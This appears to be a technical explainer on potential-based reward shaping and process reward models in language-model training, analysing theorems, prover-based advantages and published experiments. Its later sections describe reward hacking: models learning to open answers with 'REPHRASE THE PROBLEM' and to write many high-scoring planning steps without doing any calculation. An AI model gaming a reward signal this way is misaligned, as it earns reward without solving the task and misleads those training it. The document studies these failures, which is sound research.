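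r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) for the first, and

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)] for the second.

These are the same expression rearranged, so two learners with the same experiences make the same updates. In the fraction problem, the potential is 0.6 before step 3 and 0.9 after the correct step 3. If the shaped learner's table starts at zero, its first error for that step is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The other learner's table starts at 0.6 and 0.9 in those two states, and its first error is also 0.3.

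The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between Q-values, so the two learners behave alike. The result extends to related algorithms that update each estimate using the next one, but it assumes that the values are stored in a table and the potential is fixed. Wiewiora concluded that designers who use a table should initialize it with the potential instead of shaping the reward. He left open what shaping adds when there are too many states for a table.

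The equivalence also shows how a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on goal-reaching tasks. If the Q-values start too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and actions have predictable results, that time grows only polynomially. This is because an agent visits overrated states and learns that they are worse than expected, but may never visit underrated ones.

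### Even a perfect potential can fail to help

If Φ equals the optimal value function V*, the average shaped reward for an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. The agent could then choose well by looking only at the next reward. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) uses similar reasoning to argue that potential-based shaping can be optimally efficient at assigning credit to actions.

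For text, however, V* doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A policy that can write anything can also correct the slip at step 3, so with no discounting and enough room, V* is 1 for every unfinished text. Every step before the last, including the slip, would earn zero. Value estimates can distinguish these steps only because they measure how likely a particular, fallible model is to succeed.

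A Q-learning agent may also fail to use an informative V*. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko gave an agent V* as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied the initial value of all its Q-values. With an initial value of −1 or 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. With 0, it learned fast but took much longer to become reliable. When Q-values start too low, a bad move can look better than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it. If they start too high, the estimate for each move falls once the agent tries it, so the agent has to try them all, often several times.

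To fix this, they add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This changes every shaping reward before the last by the same amount, b, and leaves the best policy unchanged. They choose b to cancel the mismatch between the starting Q-values and the task's ordinary step reward. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, only the matching b led to the best route within 250,000 steps. When each step was rewarded with −1, the agent with the matching b either learned very quickly or did not learn at all within the training budget. This b required large negative potentials, which made any ending look attractive, including running out of time. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, shaping helped a neural-network learner when b was zero or negative, but a positive b kept its score near zero.

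Multiplying the potential by a constant cannot replace this adjustment. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and other moves give 0, the potentials have to stay within a range of width 1. Otherwise, reaching the goal can look bad at first, or failing can look good. Discounting also causes a problem for positive potentials, because the shaping reward is positive only if the score rises by more than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. With γ = 0.99, a robot whose progress score rises from 0.9 to 0.905 receives a shaping reward of −0.004. The best policy is unaffected, but slow progress near the end of a task looks bad early in training.

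### In policy-gradient training, a potential is a baseline

Language models usually learn by policy gradients, without a table of Q-values. The algorithm samples a solution and changes the probability of each step in proportion to its return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end. If the terminal potential is zero, shaping changes the return-to-go at step t from Gₜ to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ).

The correct step 3 earns a shaping reward of +0.3, but the last step earns −0.9, so the return-to-go of step 3 is the outcome reward minus 0.6. The slip's return-to-go is also the outcome reward minus 0.6, whatever score the learned model gives it, because the score after the step cancels. The shaping rewards therefore add nothing to the return-to-go that distinguishes the two steps, and the policy still has to learn from final answers which is better.

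*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. The update multiplies the return-to-go by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen step. Because the probabilities of all possible steps sum to 1, this gradient averages to zero, and so does its product with any number that does not depend on which step is chosen. The potential acts as a baseline, a number of this kind that policy-gradient algorithms often subtract to reduce noise.

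We can calculate the noise for step 3. Suppose one parameter controls the odds between the correct step, which has probability 0.625, and the slip. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.375 for the correct step and −0.625 for the slip.

| Potential before step 3 | Return-to-go if right or wrong | Average update | Variance | Samples needed to match 100 unshaped ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
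| 0 (no shaping) | 1 or 0 | 0.1875 | 0.059 | 100 |
| 0.6 (the model's own chance of success) | 0.4 or −0.6 | 0.1875 | 0.030 | 52 |
| 1 (the best policy's chance of success) | 0 or −1 | 0.1875 | 0.105 | 180 |

A good estimate roughly halves the number of samples needed, but with any potential above 0.8, the noise is worse than with no shaping. Gupta and colleagues specifically warn that the optimal value function can be harmful in this way when used as a potential for a policy that is still mediocre.

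Many algorithms already train a second network, called the critic, to estimate value, and subtract its estimate from the return-to-go. If the critic is exact, shaping with a potential Φ has no effect, because it lowers both the return-to-go and the critic's value by Φ(s) and their difference stays the same. If the critic is still learning, shaping has the same effect as using Φ plus the critic's output as the value estimate. A good potential therefore gives the critic a better start, and this benefit fades as the critic learns.

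### Learning faster by relying on the potential

A potential can help more if the algorithm also shortens the horizon, meaning how far ahead it looks when it judges an action. Generalized advantage estimation, a standard way to do this, starts from the residual

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is the reward shaped with the critic's value V. It then adds up the residuals from step t onward, with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on, where λ lies between 0 and 1. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, at λ = 1 the sum telescopes to the return-to-go minus V(sₜ), while smaller values rely more on the critic. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes the method as reward shaping followed by a steeper discount, which cuts off noise from long delays.

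At λ = 1, the correct step 3 gets a credit of +0.4 when the final answer is right and −0.6 when it is wrong. At λ = 0, it always gets +0.3, its true advantage. But the slip with the overrated score of 0.95 gets +0.35 at λ = 0, so training favours the slip. With full returns (λ = 1), the later deduction of 0.95 cancels this error, but at λ = 0 the slip's credit excludes that deduction.

Between these extremes, whether the slip gets more credit than the correct step depends on the delay before the answer. If the answer comes k steps after the slip and the score stays at 0.95 until then, the slip's average credit is 0.35 − 0.85λᵏ, while the correct step's is 0.3. If the answer comes on the next step, the slip gets more credit only if λ is below 0.06. At λ = 0.95, it gets more credit once the answer is 56 or more steps away, which is only a few lines of text if each token counts as a step. Unlike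 a fixed potential, a critic that keeps training on the model's own attempts can learn to lower that score of 0.95.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, make this trade deliberately. They argue that shaping alone need not speed up learning, even with V* as the potential, because the algorithm still estimates long-term consequences itself. Their method changes the reward to r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and the discount factor to λγ, where h is a guess at V*. λ starts small and rises towards 1, so the agent relies less on the guess as it gains experience.

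They split the agent's shortfall from the best policy into regret, from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and bias, from solving the wrong task. If h is within ε of V* in every state, after allowing for a constant offset, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the worst-case bound is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. In a ten-state example with λ = 0.5, the values of a random policy led to the best policy, but those of a short-sighted policy did not. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the row of states in the same way as V*.

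Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 random seeds each. It usually learned much faster than soft actor-critic, a standard control algorithm, though the gain was small on one task and the method may have settled on a worse policy on another. Soft actor-critic did worse with potential-based shaping than with the original reward. They attribute this partly to the change in the scale of rewards and values, to which soft actor-critic is very sensitive. The comparison somewhat favours their method because they tuned two extra settings for it. On one task, the best schedule kept λ near 0.95 throughout, so the agent never stopped relying on the guess and the guarantee of policy invariance did not apply.

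### When the potential changes during training

Designers often retrain a value estimate while the policy learns, so the same state has different scores at different times. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend the theorem to this case by adding the time of each visit to the potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The intermediate terms cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s₀, t₀) in the return. The potential does not even have to settle. Devlin and Kudenko also prove that no starting table of Q-values can reproduce this kind of shaping, since a table filled in before training cannot anticipate later changes.

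They tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new random potential for that state. In one version the potential lay between 0 and 50. In the other it lay between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. In both versions the agent learned more slowly than without shaping but still found the 41-step route. The test is limited because each state's average potential stayed the same throughout, so it covered noisy scores but not scores that drift as the policy improves.

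Retraining the estimator breaks the cancellation if the code recomputes a state's score between adding it on arrival and subtracting it on departure. If each score falls by 0.02 in between, 50 such states add 1 to an undiscounted return, as much as a correct answer does. Retraining tends to lower scores that were too high, so the agent earns extra reward for visiting overrated states.

A team training a language model can avoid this by scoring a whole batch of finished solutions with one frozen version of the potential and retraining the potential only afterwards. If the team retrains it on the batch first, the score of a state already reflects how the chosen steps turned out. The potential then depends on the action, so the proof by Gupta and colleagues that the average update is unchanged no longer applies.

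Some algorithms keep past moves in a replay buffer and train on each one many times. If the buffer stores shaped rewards, it mixes old and new potentials. Suppose a state scored 0.3 when the agent tried one action there and 0.6 when it later tried another. The stored rewards deduct 0.3 from the first action and 0.6 from the second, so the first looks 0.3 better than it should compared with the second. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the raw moves and recomputing the modified rewards during training. Each time a move is replayed, the code should use the current potential for the states before and after it, not the scores recorded when the agent made the move.

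Recomputing the rewards does not update the Q-values the agent has already learned. If a state's potential rises by 0.1, all its correct shaped Q-values fall by 0.1, and the stored ones are wrong until further training corrects them. Müller and Kudenko leave this problem to future work, and Bahrpeyma describes how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning as unresolved.

### Bootstrapped Reward Shaping

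A designer who knew the optimal value function would have no need to train the agent. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate instead. At training step n, the potential is

Φₙ(s) = η max Qₙ(s, a), with the maximum over actions a,

where η is a constant that sets the strength of the shaping. This requires no extra model or data, and they changed one line of code in an existing algorithm to add it.

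The paper proves that tabular learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The Q-values then approach Q*(s, a) − ηV*(s)/(1 + η), which leaves the best action unchanged. The theorem gives the final potential as V*/(1 + η), but the proof derives ηV*/(1 + η), which is the version consistent with these Q-values.

The proof does not cover the paper's main experiments. At the discount factor of 0.99 used for Atari video games, the upper limit on η is about 0.005, but the experiments used η from 0.5 to 10, which is 100 to 2,000 times the limit. The paper's formulas do imply that if learning converges with a positive η, it converges to Q-values with the correct best actions, but only experiments can show whether it converges at these values of η. In a small grid world, convergence kept getting faster as η increased to about three times the proven limit, where it took roughly 20% fewer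 steps.

Adamczyk and colleagues compared a standard deep Q-learning agent with and without the shaping on 40 Atari games, with 10 million training steps and five runs per setting. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubling in five of those, and fell in six. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. For the game-by-game figures, they picked the best of six values of η for each game after seeing the scores. With only five runs per setting, this selection makes the gains look larger than they are. A single η of about 2 worked best across the games as a whole.

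It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that for a simple learner of state values, this shaping has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learning rate triples and the rewards shrink to a third of their size. For a learner of Q-values, which is closer to the one in the experiments, their derivation adds a term that lowers the Q-values of actions already estimated to be worse than the best one. Neither result describes the Atari agent exactly, but both suggest testing an unshaped agent with the same changes to its learning rate and reward scale as a control.

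## Do step-level advantage rewards count as potential-based shaping?

Step-level advantage rewards count as potential-based shaping if the training code sums the advantages through the end of the solution. The method that Setlur and colleagues introduced in 2024 instead credits each step with only its own advantage, so the cancellation that the 1999 theorem relies on does not occur. The theorem therefore does not cover the method, but the lack of cancellation is also a source of the method's effect, because exact advantages that cancelled would only multiply the outcome reward by a constant.

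### The prover and the effective reward

Setlur and colleagues judge a step by how much it changes the success rate of a second policy, the prover μ, which completes unfinished solutions. The step's reward is the prover's advantage, A^μ(s, a), where the superscript refers to the prover rather than the model being trained. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a network that estimates this advantage without running the prover each time.

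During training, the progress reward is added to the outcome reward with a weight α. If π is the model being trained, the credit for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

which the paper calls the effective reward. The policy-gradient update changes the probability of the step in proportion to this credit. Setlur and colleagues cite the 1999 paper as an inspiration for adding progress to the outcome reward, though they use "potential function" loosely, for the step reward itself. The potential in the sense of the theorem would be V^μ, and A^μ is its change.

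Training a PAV involves sampling full solutions and computing Monte Carlo labels for their intermediate steps. With a small budget, sampling more solutions with fewer completions each gave better verifiers, but with a large budget it was better to sample more completions, which make the labels less noisy. Other verifiers were trained on the steps up to a "first pit", the first step in a failed attempt from which no completion succeeded. The search for these pits started from states with a high success rate. Verifiers trained this way did better than those trained on randomly sampled solutions, especially when there were few solutions to learn from.

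For each base model, over 300,000 labelled prefixes were collected, with 20 completions per prefix, and Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, was fine-tuned to predict the labels. The network predicts a success rate for each prefix, and the advantage is each prediction minus the one before it.

### Which provers give a signal

The obvious choice of prover is the model itself, but its own advantages add nothing. The effective reward becomes

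Q^π(s, a) + αA^π(s, a) = (1 + α)Q^π(s, a) − αV^π(s).

The last term does not depend on the step, so it is only a baseline. Setlur and colleagues say that the update is exactly the same as with outcome rewards alone, but it is 1 + α times as large, in the same direction. The scaling acts like a higher learning rate or, if training penalises drift from a reference model, like a weaker penalty.

A very weak prover fails from almost every state and a very strong one succeeds from almost every state. Either way, the success rate barely changes from one step to the next, so the advantages are close to zero. Best-of-K provers, which make K attempts and succeed if any is correct, illustrate this. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table gives the difference in the prover's success rate between a better and a worse step.

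| Attempts K | Easy problem (q = 0.9 or 0.1) | Hard problem (q = 0.02 or 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.038 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 512 | below 0.001 | 0.006 |

On the hard problem, 32 attempts make the difference between the steps 20 times larger. On the easy one, they nearly erase it.

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea in a toy task, where a small network had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden run of five tokens. The reward was 1 if the whole run appeared and 0 otherwise. A single parameter set the prover's strength, and they estimated advantages almost exactly from more than 100 completions per state. The network started out about as good as a prover of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10 and α = 1, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates. Training on outcome rewards alone was ineffective, and only provers with strengths between 8 and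 15 helped.

A similar pattern appeared when the effective reward was used to choose among partial solutions from a fixed model. For Gemma 2B, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For Gemma 27B, the weaker 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

### When the code adds the advantages up

Suppose a solution ends in state s_T with outcome reward R. The prover has nothing left to do there, so its success rate is simply R. The exact advantages from any earlier state sₜ onward therefore telescope:

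A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) + … + A^μ(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) = R − V^μ(sₜ).

Adding α times this sum to the outcome reward gives a return-to-go of

(1 + α)R − αV^μ(sₜ).

The model cannot change V^μ(sₜ) by choosing a different next step, so the best policy stays the same. In the fraction problem, if the prover starts with a success rate of 0.3, the step advantages sum to 0.7 for a right answer and −0.3 for a wrong one. These are the same totals that the outcome reward plus shaping gave earlier.

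The terminal potential here is R, which breaks the earlier rule that it be zero or constant. This is harmless because the leftover term, αR, ranks finished solutions exactly as the outcome reward does.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove the general result, which also covers tasks with random transitions, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* For any two policies π and μ, the average sum of μ's advantages along π's episodes equals π's average return minus μ's. Since μ's average return doesn't depend on π, a policy that maximises the summed advantages also maximises the true return, however good or bad the prover μ is.

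With a learned success rate V̂, the step rewards from sₜ onward sum to V̂(s_T) − V̂(sₜ). Errors at the states in between cancel, and an error at sₜ only shifts the baseline, but an error at the final state remains. With α = 5, a weight Setlur and colleagues used, a wrong answer would earn more total reward than a right one whenever the verifier scored it more than 0.2 higher. Scoring every finished solution by its checked outcome, or scoring them all zero, removes this error.

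Jia and colleagues also bound the damage when a network predicts the advantages directly, so that its errors need not cancel. Let H be the number of steps, ε the root-mean-square error on some set of training examples, and C the largest ratio between how often any policy visits a step and how often that step appears in the examples. Maximising the learned reward then costs at most

2H√C·ε

in average return. For text, C is enormous, since some policy writes any given solution every time. With four steps and only ten possible wordings for each, there are 11,110 partial or complete solutions, so C is at least 11,110. The bound is then at least 843ε, which is informative only if ε is below about 0.001.

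*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows more generally that optimal behaviour under a process reward depends on the cumulative value of each action, not on its individual step score.

### When each step gets only its own advantage

The objective that Setlur and colleagues optimise does not add the advantages up in this way. It is

(average outcome reward of π) + α Σ_h E[A^μ(s_h, a_h)],

where the states s_h come from the previous version of the model and only the steps a_h come from the current one. Because the states are fixed, the gradient ignores how a step changes the states that follow. Each step gets its own advantage, with no later deduction. In the terms of generalized advantage estimation, the outcome part of the credit uses λ = 1 and the progress part uses λ = 0. If the states came from the current model instead, the sum would equal π's average return minus μ's, and its gradient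 would only lengthen the outcome gradient.

Suppose a state has two possible steps. After the first, the model succeeds 60% of the time, but the step lowers the prover's chance of success by 0.1. After the second, the model succeeds 50% of the time, but the step raises the prover's chance by 0.2. The effective rewards are 0.6 − 0.1α and 0.5 + 0.2α, which are equal at α = 1/3.

| α | First step | Second step | Preferred |
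|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | first |
| 0.2 (Gemma 27B, search) | 0.58 | 0.54 | first |
| 0.5 (Gemma 2B and 9B, search) | 0.55 | 0.60 | second |
| 3 (Gemma 9B, training) | 0.30 | 1.10 | second |
| 5 (Gemma 2B, training) | 0.10 | 1.50 | second |

If the advantages were summed, the average credits would be 0.6(1 + α) and 0.5(1 + α), each minus the same baseline, so the first step would have the higher average at every α.

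A best-of-K prover built from the current model never causes such a reversal, because 1 − (1 − q)^K rises with q and so preserves the model's ranking of the steps. But a prover that is a different model, or that stays fixed while the model learns, can rank the steps differently.

A reversal during training need not ruin the final policy. The 60% and 50% describe the current model, which may later learn to succeed from both states. For text with right-or-wrong answers and exact advantages, a policy that can write anything still ends up with a right answer. This can be shown by working backwards from the end. If the policy already chooses well at all later steps, each possible next step has a Q-value of 1 if a right answer is still reachable after it and 0 if not. The prover cannot succeed from a state where no right answer is reachable, so a step into such a state also gets the lowest possible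 progress score. The effective reward can therefore influence which route the policy takes to a right answer, but it always ranks a step that keeps a right answer reachable above one that doesn't.

This argument fails when outcomes are random or graded. Suppose an agent can either patch a program or rewrite it. A patch works two times in three, whatever the next action is. A rewrite always works if the next action is right and fails otherwise. The prover always takes the wrong action after a rewrite. In the table, the agent is assumed to take the right one. Let v be the prover's success rate before the choice between patching and rewriting.

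| Choice | Agent's success | Sum of the prover's Q-values | Sum of the prover's advantages | One-step effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2/3 | 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 | 2/3 − v | 2/3 + α(2/3 − v) |
| Rewrite | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − v | 1 − αv |

Summed advantages favour the rewrite, which is the better choice. The one-step effective reward favours the patch once α exceeds 1/2, even after training has finished and with an exact prover. Summed Q-values also favour the patch, which loses 1/3 in success. Jia and colleagues likewise prove, in a second theorem, that in some tasks using a prover's Q-values as step rewards loses at least 1/3 of the maximum return. Their positive result for advantages covers only the summed version, although they present it as a guarantee for Setlur and colleagues' approach.

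Errors in the learned advantages also matter more with one-step credit, because no later deduction corrects them. At α = 5, overrating a step by 0.02 offsets a real difference of 0.1 in the chance of success. A language model also cannot succeed from every state, so a preference for steps that suit the prover may reduce its accuracy even when the advantages are exact.

### The improvement bound

Setlur and colleagues give a theorem about which provers help. They consider a small update with learning rate η and α = 1, in a setting where each state has its own adjustable probabilities. Their lower bound on the gain in average success is proportional to

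η · E[Var(A^μ) − E(A^μ·A^π)].

The variance and the average inside the brackets are over the steps the model might take. They call the first term distinguishability. The second measures alignment, and is positive if the prover and the model tend to favour the same steps. With the minus sign, the bound would rise as the prover disagreed more with the model, which contradicts their explanation that the two should not be too misaligned.

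One line of the proof adds the alignment term, which follows from the line before, but the next line subtracts it without justification. Restoring the plus sign does not repair the theorem, because an earlier line also reverses a subtraction. The steps before that line give a lower bound with the old probabilities minus the new ones, but the proof continues with the new minus the old.

The gain can be worked out directly. A small update changes the probability of step a by about

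η·π(a|s)·[A^π(s, a) + α(A^μ(s, a) − average of A^μ)].

Multiplying by A^π(s, a) and adding over all steps gives the gain from this state. The average of A^π is zero, so the part with the average of A^μ drops out, which leaves

η·(Var[A^π] + α·E[A^μ·A^π]).

The prover's variance does not appear. A prover speeds up the next update only if its advantages agree with the model's own on average.

The published bound cannot hold with either sign on its alignment term, as a simple case shows. A model may almost always succeed, whichever of two phrasings it chooses, while a prover can continue from only one of them. The prover's advantages then vary a lot, so the bound implies a clear improvement, but the model has almost no room to improve. The model's own advantages are near zero, so the alignment term is also near zero and its sign makes no difference.

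Suppose the model chooses each step half the time in the earlier case, where the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5. Its own advantages are then +0.05 and −0.05, their variance is 0.0025, and the alignment is −0.0075. At α = 1, the gain from this choice is −0.005η, so the update makes the model slightly worse there. The published expression gives a gain of +0.03η, or +0.015η with the sign restored.

The correction also weakens the argument for best-of-K provers. When success is rare, their advantages are about K times the model's own. The paper concludes that distinguishability, and therefore the improvement, grows with K², but the corrected gain, η(1 + αK)·Var[A^π], grows only linearly with K. The paper's proof that a weaker prover can improve a stronger model also relies on the faulty bound, though the experiments with weak provers don't. The corrected formula covers a single update, so it doesn't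 rule out longer-term benefits. Setlur and colleagues see the main benefit in exploration, where a step that becomes more likely now may lead to correct solutions much later.

### Training Gemma on mathematics

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and 9B on a standard set of competition problems called MATH. Both models had first learned from worked solutions and then from their own correct ones. With PAV rewards, accuracy rose by 11 points for the 2B model and 15 points for the 9B model. Both ended more than 7 points above the same models trained with outcome rewards alone. The 2B model reached the higher accuracy with about six times fewer training samples, and the 9B result was similar. (The abstract gives slightly lower figures, over 6 points and five to six times.)

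They chose α on a validation set, and most values between 0.5 and 6 beat outcome-only training. The best prover for both models was the 2B model before reinforcement learning. The models in training overtook this prover within a few updates, but a verifier that measured the prover's progress continued to help. An updated prover might have helped more, but they could not test one.

The models trained with PAVs also produced more varied solutions. When a model had up to 128 attempts at each problem, PAV training still led outcome-only training by more than 7 points. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only 2B model did worse than the supervised model from before reinforcement learning. With search, the PAV-trained model solved many problems in 16 or 32 attempts that the supervised model had missed in 256. These results fit the exploration account. Outcome rewards lower the probability of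 every step in a failed solution, while one-step progress rewards can raise the probability of a good step even if the final answer is wrong. Summed advantages would lose this benefit, because a good step in a failed solution would get a credit of −αV^μ(sₜ), the same as any other step from that state.

The sixfold saving leaves out the compute used to build the verifier. The 2B run made 10,000 updates with batches of 32, which is 320,000 solutions if each item in a batch is one solution. The verifier's training data used 300,000 prefixes with 20 completions each, or about 6 million completions. These are shorter than full solutions, and several training runs can share one verifier, but a single run with PAVs would use more compute in total. The 2B model also learned from a verifier more than four times its size.

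The size of the updates may also be a factor. A useful control would leave out the prover and multiply the outcome reward by 1 + α, because summing exact advantages would have the same effect. If PAVs still did better than this control, the improvement would have to come from crediting steps one at a time.

### "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM"

Setlur and colleagues also tried the prover's success rate after each step, Q^μ, instead of the change in that rate, A^μ, and the model learned to open its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". They saw similar behaviour in several training runs.

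A strong prover that succeeds 90% of the time before a restatement will succeed about 90% of the time after it, so the restatement earns about 0.9 under Q^μ and about 0 under A^μ. This difference matters because training updates the model from only the few steps it samples. When every sampled step has a large positive reward, whichever step the model tries first becomes more likely, and the model may settle on it before it tries better ones. If every update considered all possible steps, the difference would not matter, because Q^μ and A^μ differ by V^μ(s), which is the same for every step taken from s.

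The training code subtracted a learned baseline, which should have removed this constant if the baseline was accurate. The failure suggests it was not accurate enough early in training. A^μ avoids the problem by directly subtracting the prover's success rate before the step, so a step that makes no progress starts with a progress reward near zero.

According to the main text, these models only rephrase the question and fail to solve it. In all four appendix examples, however, the model goes on to attempt the problem. It correctly gives 5n + 10 as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n, but it gets at least two of the other problems wrong. For example, it answers 104,005 for the number of ways to choose 4 people from 25, when the correct answer is 12,650.

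### Reimplementations and successors

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the Gemma training experiments. The closest test is in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025), which reimplemented progress rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On small graphs with three branches of three nodes, it succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and it learned to solve the task with either progress rewards or outcome rewards alone.

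On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model never found a correct path, so all outcome rewards were zero. A best-of-4 prover built from the original model also failed, so all the advantages were zero too. Prakash and Buvanesh then built best-of-4 provers from two models they had trained to solve 65% and 85% of these graphs. These provers gave non-zero advantages on about 50% and 60% of steps, respectively, but the model still solved none of the graphs. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space.

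Only one-step credit could have helped here, because with no successes, summed advantages give every step from the same state the same credit, −αV^μ(sₜ). One-step credit did distinguish the steps, but the model learned the wrong thing from it. Prakash and Buvanesh blame poor alignment between prover and model, which is consistent with the corrected bound. The provers may also have been too strong by the standards of the 2024 paper. If all graphs were equally hard, taking the best of four attempts would raise a 65% model to over 98%. The model learned the task with outcome rewards alone once graphs with five branches of five nodes were added to the training data.

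The test covers one small model and one artificial task, and it estimated advantages from fresh completions instead of a trained verifier. It therefore does not contradict the gains on mathematics, where the starting models already solved some problems. But it shows that a prover with a high success rate and non-zero advantages is not enough. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes in passing the results of process reward models so far as mixed, and cites the 2024 paper as one example.

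*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which shares authors with the 2024 paper, applies the idea to long reasoning. It divides the reasoning into episodes, such as separate attempts at the problem, and rewards each episode for raising the chance of a correct answer. The prover is the same model, made to stop reasoning and give its best guess. The paper allows the code either to reward each episode separately or to give the sum of these rewards at the end. By the derivation above, the sum telescopes to the chance of success after the last episode minus the chance before the first, so it no longer matters which episode made the progress. This implies a larger difference between the two options than the gradient noise the paper describes.

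Two methods keep the process signal closer to the outcome reward. *ProbePO* (2026) picks a few points in a solution where the model seems uncertain and estimates its chance of success there from the current model's own completions, without a separate prover. By the argument about a model's own advantages, accurate estimates can make the updates less noisy but cannot add a preference that the outcome reward lacks. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies each turn's outcome credit by a positive weight, and the weights in an episode average one. Process scores can then change the size of a turn's credit but not its sign. This rules out rewarding a good step in an attempt with negative outcome credit, which Setlur and colleagues rely on for exploration. The paper also notes that the direction of the overall update can still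 change.

Later papers have kept the one-step form when they use PAVs for comparison. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), for example, defines its PAV baseline as the current model's success rate plus α times the change in the prover's success rate. In robotics, the need for completions is a more basic obstacle. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that estimating success rates from completions takes many episodes from the same state, and a physical robot cannot return to a state at will. The paper proposes a different form of process reward and reports that it outperforms the forms used for language models.

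## How do language models exploit errors in process reward models?

A language model trained on a PRM's scores can earn more reward without solving more problems, and published training runs show four causes. If the code sums the scores, the model gains by writing more high-scoring steps. If the code averages them, the model gains by changing where steps begin and end. Neither problem requires a wrong score, because both come from how the code combines the scores. A PRM that reads only the text so far may also give a high score to an answer that stops before doing any work. Training can also lead the model to write kinds of text that the PRM's training data lacked.

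DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes this and cites the paper for the danger that a model will exploit rewards computed by a neural network. All the training runs in this section used Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, so they show that the failures occur, but not how common they would be in larger models.

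### Summed scores

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know why PRMs that are good at choosing among finished solutions do badly as training rewards. They trained a PRM on the human step labels of PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen group's PRM trained on human labels. They then used their PRM to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 8,000 competition problems.

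The usual credit for a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with this rule collapsed at update 25, even when the model also received a reward for checked answers on a tenth of the problems. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

For example, in one wrong solution from these runs, the first three steps plan the calculation and the other six carry it out. The PRM correctly gives the faulty steps negative scores. The last two columns show the credit under the min-form rule, the team's alternative.

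| Step | PRM score | Credit from summed scores | Credit from exact minimum | Credit with T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
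| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

With summed scores, the first planning step gets a credit of 2.54 in a solution that fails, while most of the calculation gets negative credit. If the model had stopped after the plan, its total would have been 2.71, more than the whole solution earned. A plan of seven steps with scores around 0.9 would earn 6.3. The trained model did something very similar when asked to add three trigonometric terms. It wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never put in a number. This behaviour can arise even when the PRM judges each step correctly.

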